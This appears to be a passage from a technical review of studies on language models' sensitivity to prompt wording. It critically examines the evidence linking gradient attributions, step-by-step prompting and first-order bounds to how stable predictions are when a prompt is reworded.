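Some researchers have instead looked for a general link between attribution scores and stability. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, compared eight styles of prompt on six models. They altered part of each query, ran the model on the original and the altered versions, and counted how many predictions differed from the most common one:

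```
sensitivity = 1 − (count of the most common prediction) / (number of predictions)
```

If a model labels three of five sentences (an original and four altered versions) "acceptable" and the other two "unacceptable", its sensitivity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

Across models and prompt styles, sensitivity had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy. Lu and colleagues therefore propose using sensitivity to estimate accuracy without labelled data. But the models sampled their answers at random, so an uncertain model could change its answer even if the prompt stayed the same. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the correlation weakened to −0.55.

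The comparison also included two prompt styles that contained the correct answer. Most models could copy that answer, which gave them high accuracy and low sensitivity.

Consistent answers can also be a sign of a poor model. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, consistency across paraphrases rose with accuracy among the larger models (a correlation of 0.79) but fell with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion weights (−0.51). Six of the small models had almost identical scores of 22% to 27% on every benchmark, as if they had always picked the same option, which would make their answers perfectly consistent but useless.

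#### The link with gradient norms

Lu and colleagues computed gradient norms for GPT-JT, a model with 6 billion weights, to explain differences in sensitivity. They averaged the scores separately for the query's tokens and for the surrounding instruction and template tokens. Sensitivity was lower when the gap in favour of the surrounding tokens was larger, with a correlation of −0.76 across 15 combinations of dataset and prompt style. They argue that changes to the query matter less when the output depends more on the rest of the prompt.

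Here are the results for two of the datasets, with scores in thousandths. The CoLA task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical, and the MNLI task is to decide how two sentences are logically related.

| Dataset | Prompt style | Query tokens | Surrounding tokens | Gap | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Plain instruction | 4.17 | 12.74 | 8.57 | 30.2% |
| CoLA | "In Bob's opinion" | 3.75 | 11.43 | 7.68 | 28.4% |
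| CoLA | Answer included | 7.65 | 23.66 | 16.01 | 0.0% |
| MNLI | Plain instruction | 3.10 | 12.79 | 9.69 | 43.8% |
| MNLI | "In Bob's opinion" | 1.68 | 6.71 | 5.03 | 42.7% |
| MNLI | Answer included | 3.61 | 17.18 | 13.57 | 3.1% |

Much of the correlation comes from the prompts that include the answer. Without them, it weakens to −0.57, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), according to a footnote. What remains comes mostly from differences between datasets. On three of the five datasets, the ordinary style with the larger gap was also the more sensitive of the two, the opposite of the predicted pattern. On MNLI, the gap nearly halved while sensitivity hardly changed.

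The proposed explanation also doesn't fit well with the results for prompts that include the answer. On four of the five datasets, the query's tokens had higher gradient norms in these prompts than in the plain ones, so small changes to the query should have had more effect on the score that the gradient explains. Yet the label almost never changed, likely because the correct label's lead, which gradient norms don't measure, was too large for even a sizeable shift to reverse.

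Lu and colleagues altered the query and kept each style of prompt fixed, so their study also doesn't show what happens when a user rewords the instruction. The altered queries were not paraphrases, and some made little sense. For example, "What do animals do when an enemy is approaching?" became "What is an enemy of HTML?", and a model that answers these differently isn't making a mistake. If high gradient norms did mean high sensitivity, the results would suggest that rewording the instruction has more effect than rewording the query, but the study didn't test this. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the change in predictions across rephrasings of the prompt, which would be a better measure for such a test.

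### Step-by-step prompts and steadier scores

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) reworded whole questions in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*. They gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters) 50 questions from each of four datasets. Every prompt had eight demonstrations, which showed either just the answer or reasoning followed by the answer. They marked the relevant words in each question by hand and scored them with gradient norm, input times gradient, and the contrastive versions of both.

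The step-by-step prompts lowered the scores of the relevant words on every dataset and with every method. Wu and colleagues also reworded the coin-flip puzzles and school mathematics problems without changing their meaning, for example by joining two sentences into "Maybelle flips the coin, but Shalonda does not". The scores of the relevant words differed a lot between the original and reworded versions with ordinary prompts, but were nearly constant with step-by-step prompts. The researchers conclude that step-by-step prompts make the model more robust to rewording.

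The variation may be smaller because the scores themselves are smaller. If a word's score goes from 10 to 14 with an ordinary prompt and from 1.0 to 1.4 with a step-by-step prompt, the second change is much smaller, but both are 40% increases. The researchers note that their graph for step-by-step prompts covers a far smaller range, and take this as further support. But they compared absolute scores, which don't show whether the relative variation shrank. Dividing each change by the average score would show whether it did.

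The question's direct scores may also be low because the model can get much of the information it needs from its own reasoning, as in the problem about Ann's pens. Rewording the prompt could change that reasoning, and therefore the answer, while those scores stay low.

Accuracy gives little support for greater robustness either:

| GPT-J, correct answers out of 50 | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
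|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25 | 32 |
| Common-sense questions | 16 | 19 |
| Coin flips, original | 37 | 37 |
| Coin flips, reworded | 37 | 35 |
| School mathematics, original | 1 | 2 |
| School mathematics, reworded | 1 | 3 |

Only the film reviews show a clear improvement. The main example of steadier scores comes from the mathematics problems, where nearly all the answers were wrong, so those scores mostly explain mistakes.

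Later evidence is mixed on whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent when a prompt is reworded. Lunardi and colleagues found that prompting models to reason lowered consistency by about 7%. Faghih and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models improved both accuracy and consistency. Training may account for this difference, since the Qwen3 models have a built-in reasoning mode.

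### A bound on the difference between two prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, address the difference between two prompts directly. They treat the model as a function of a vector inside the network, with the value h₀ for one prompt and h₁ for a prompt with the same meaning. Let y be the token for the correct answer and g the gradient of its log-probability at h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the function in a straight line from h₀, gives

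```
log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) = g · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder
```

The remainder becomes negligible when the two vectors are close enough. Liu and Chu drop it and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that a dot product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths:

```
| log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) |  ≤  ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖
```

If the right-hand side were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give almost the same probability. Liu and Chu propose that language models are sensitive to wording because this bound stays large. They tested 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient's length shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between the two prompts' vectors grew from near 0 to about 70, and the bound grew with it. They also trained an image classifier for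 comparison, and its early and middle stages moved pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

#### What the bound leaves out

The difference can be small even when the bound is large. For example, if g = (0.3, −0.1) and h₁ − h₀ = (1, 3), the bound is 0.32 × 3.16 ≈ 1, but the dot product is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the linear estimate of the change is zero. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the linear estimate would be about 2% of the bound. Explaining a particular change requires the dot product, which takes direction into account.

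Without the remainder, the formula isn't a true upper bound either. For f(x) = −x², the gradient at 0 is 0, so the formula predicts no change, but moving from x = 0 to x = 1 lowers f by 1. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation can introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

The formula also uses a single vector, apparently the one at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. In a model such as Llama, two prompts that both end in "Answer:" start with the same embedding at that position. The distance and the bound then start at zero, even if the final outputs are far apart, because the formula ignores the earlier positions, where the wording differs.

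The comparison with the image classifier is flawed because the distances are on different scales. Liu and Chu set the length of every image vector to 1 before measuring distances, but a distance of 70 is possible only between much longer vectors. If a language model's vectors get longer from layer to layer, the distance between two prompts can grow even as their directions become more alike.

#### The experiments on changing the distance

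To test whether the distance causes the difference in output, Liu and Chu copied one prompt's vector into the model's run on another and then ran the remaining layers. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the average gap in log-probability without copying was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the vector a quarter of the way through the network reduced the gap to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. The gap shrank in all 11 models.

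This confirms that the vector carries information that makes the outputs differ. It is weaker evidence that the distance between the vectors is the cause, because the copy removes every difference between them, including direction. Any such copy would also be expected to produce the same pattern across layers, since copying at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the last position can take in the first prompt's wording. A stronger test would move the vector by the same distance in different directions and check whether the output changes most along the gradient.

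Liu and Chu also compared seven kinds of edit. Typing errors usually moved the vector furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with equivalents. Reordering many tokens moved it further than reordering a few. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether synonym replacements or changes in token order have more effect. These rankings compare distances inside the model, so they don't show which edits change the most answers.

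Within each model family, models with a larger average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, which is the share of template pairs where one template gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly with 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs differ in this way, so the score is 0.41. But each family has only two or three models, which is very little evidence for a trend.

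In another analysis, the choice of template explained more of the variation in logits than the choice of question, except in the two smallest GPT-2 models. This may largely reflect answer format. At least four of the 12 templates neither end in "Answer:" nor ask for a letter, so the model has less reason to begin its reply with a letter. The logits of all the letters could fall together without changing which option the model prefers. A contrastive score would avoid this problem.

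### When a gradient can predict a rewording

For a one-for-one replacement, a gradient at the original prompt gives a prediction. Let Δe be the change in the token's embedding and f the lead of one answer over the other. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance between the two prompts, then

```
f(new) − f(old) = g · Δe + error,   with |error| ≤ ½ · M · ‖Δe‖²
```

Suppose the lead is 1.0 and M is 0.2. For a replacement with ‖Δe‖ = 1 and g · Δe = −0.4, the linear estimate is off by at most 0.1, so the new lead is between 0.5 and 0.7 and the answer stays the same. For a replacement three times as far away in the same direction, the linear estimate of the change is −1.2 and the error is at most 0.9. The new lead could be anywhere from −1.1 to 0.7, so we can't tell from the gradient whether the answer changes.

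The size of the change in the embeddings matters more than whether the words are synonyms. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, but a prompt can't change by less than one token, and even that may be too large a step. Replacing several tokens at once increases the distance, and the replacements can interact, as in the example with the new verb and "Label:". Adding or moving words shifts everything after them, so there is no simple Δe.

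In practice, M is unknown for a large model, but computing the gradient at both prompts gives a partial check. The linear estimate isn't reliable if the two gradients give very different estimates of the same change. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the function could still bend between the two prompts.

Using a gradient to predict the effect of a single rewording has little practical value, because running the model on the new prompt takes less computation and gives the exact result. Gradients are more useful for screening many replacements, because one backward pass estimates the effect of replacing any token in the prompt with any other. A developer can then run the model on the few replacements that seem most likely to change the answer. Because a gradient only measures the effect of small changes to a token's embedding, this search would miss replacements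 whose effect appears only with a larger change.

Once the model has run on both prompts, Integrated Gradients from one wording to the other can still divide up a change that is too large for a linear estimate. Attributing that change to the meaning of the highest-scoring word requires a control, because a paraphrase can change answers almost as often as a change in meaning. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%.

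Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens, and measuring shifts in probability as well as changed answers. When they applied this to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of language, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and chance would produce about 6 at the 5% threshold. The same procedure detected a small gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it can pick up real effects. A developer who suspects that one word in a reworded instruction changed the answer can try several other harmless rewordings and check whether they shift the answer just as much.
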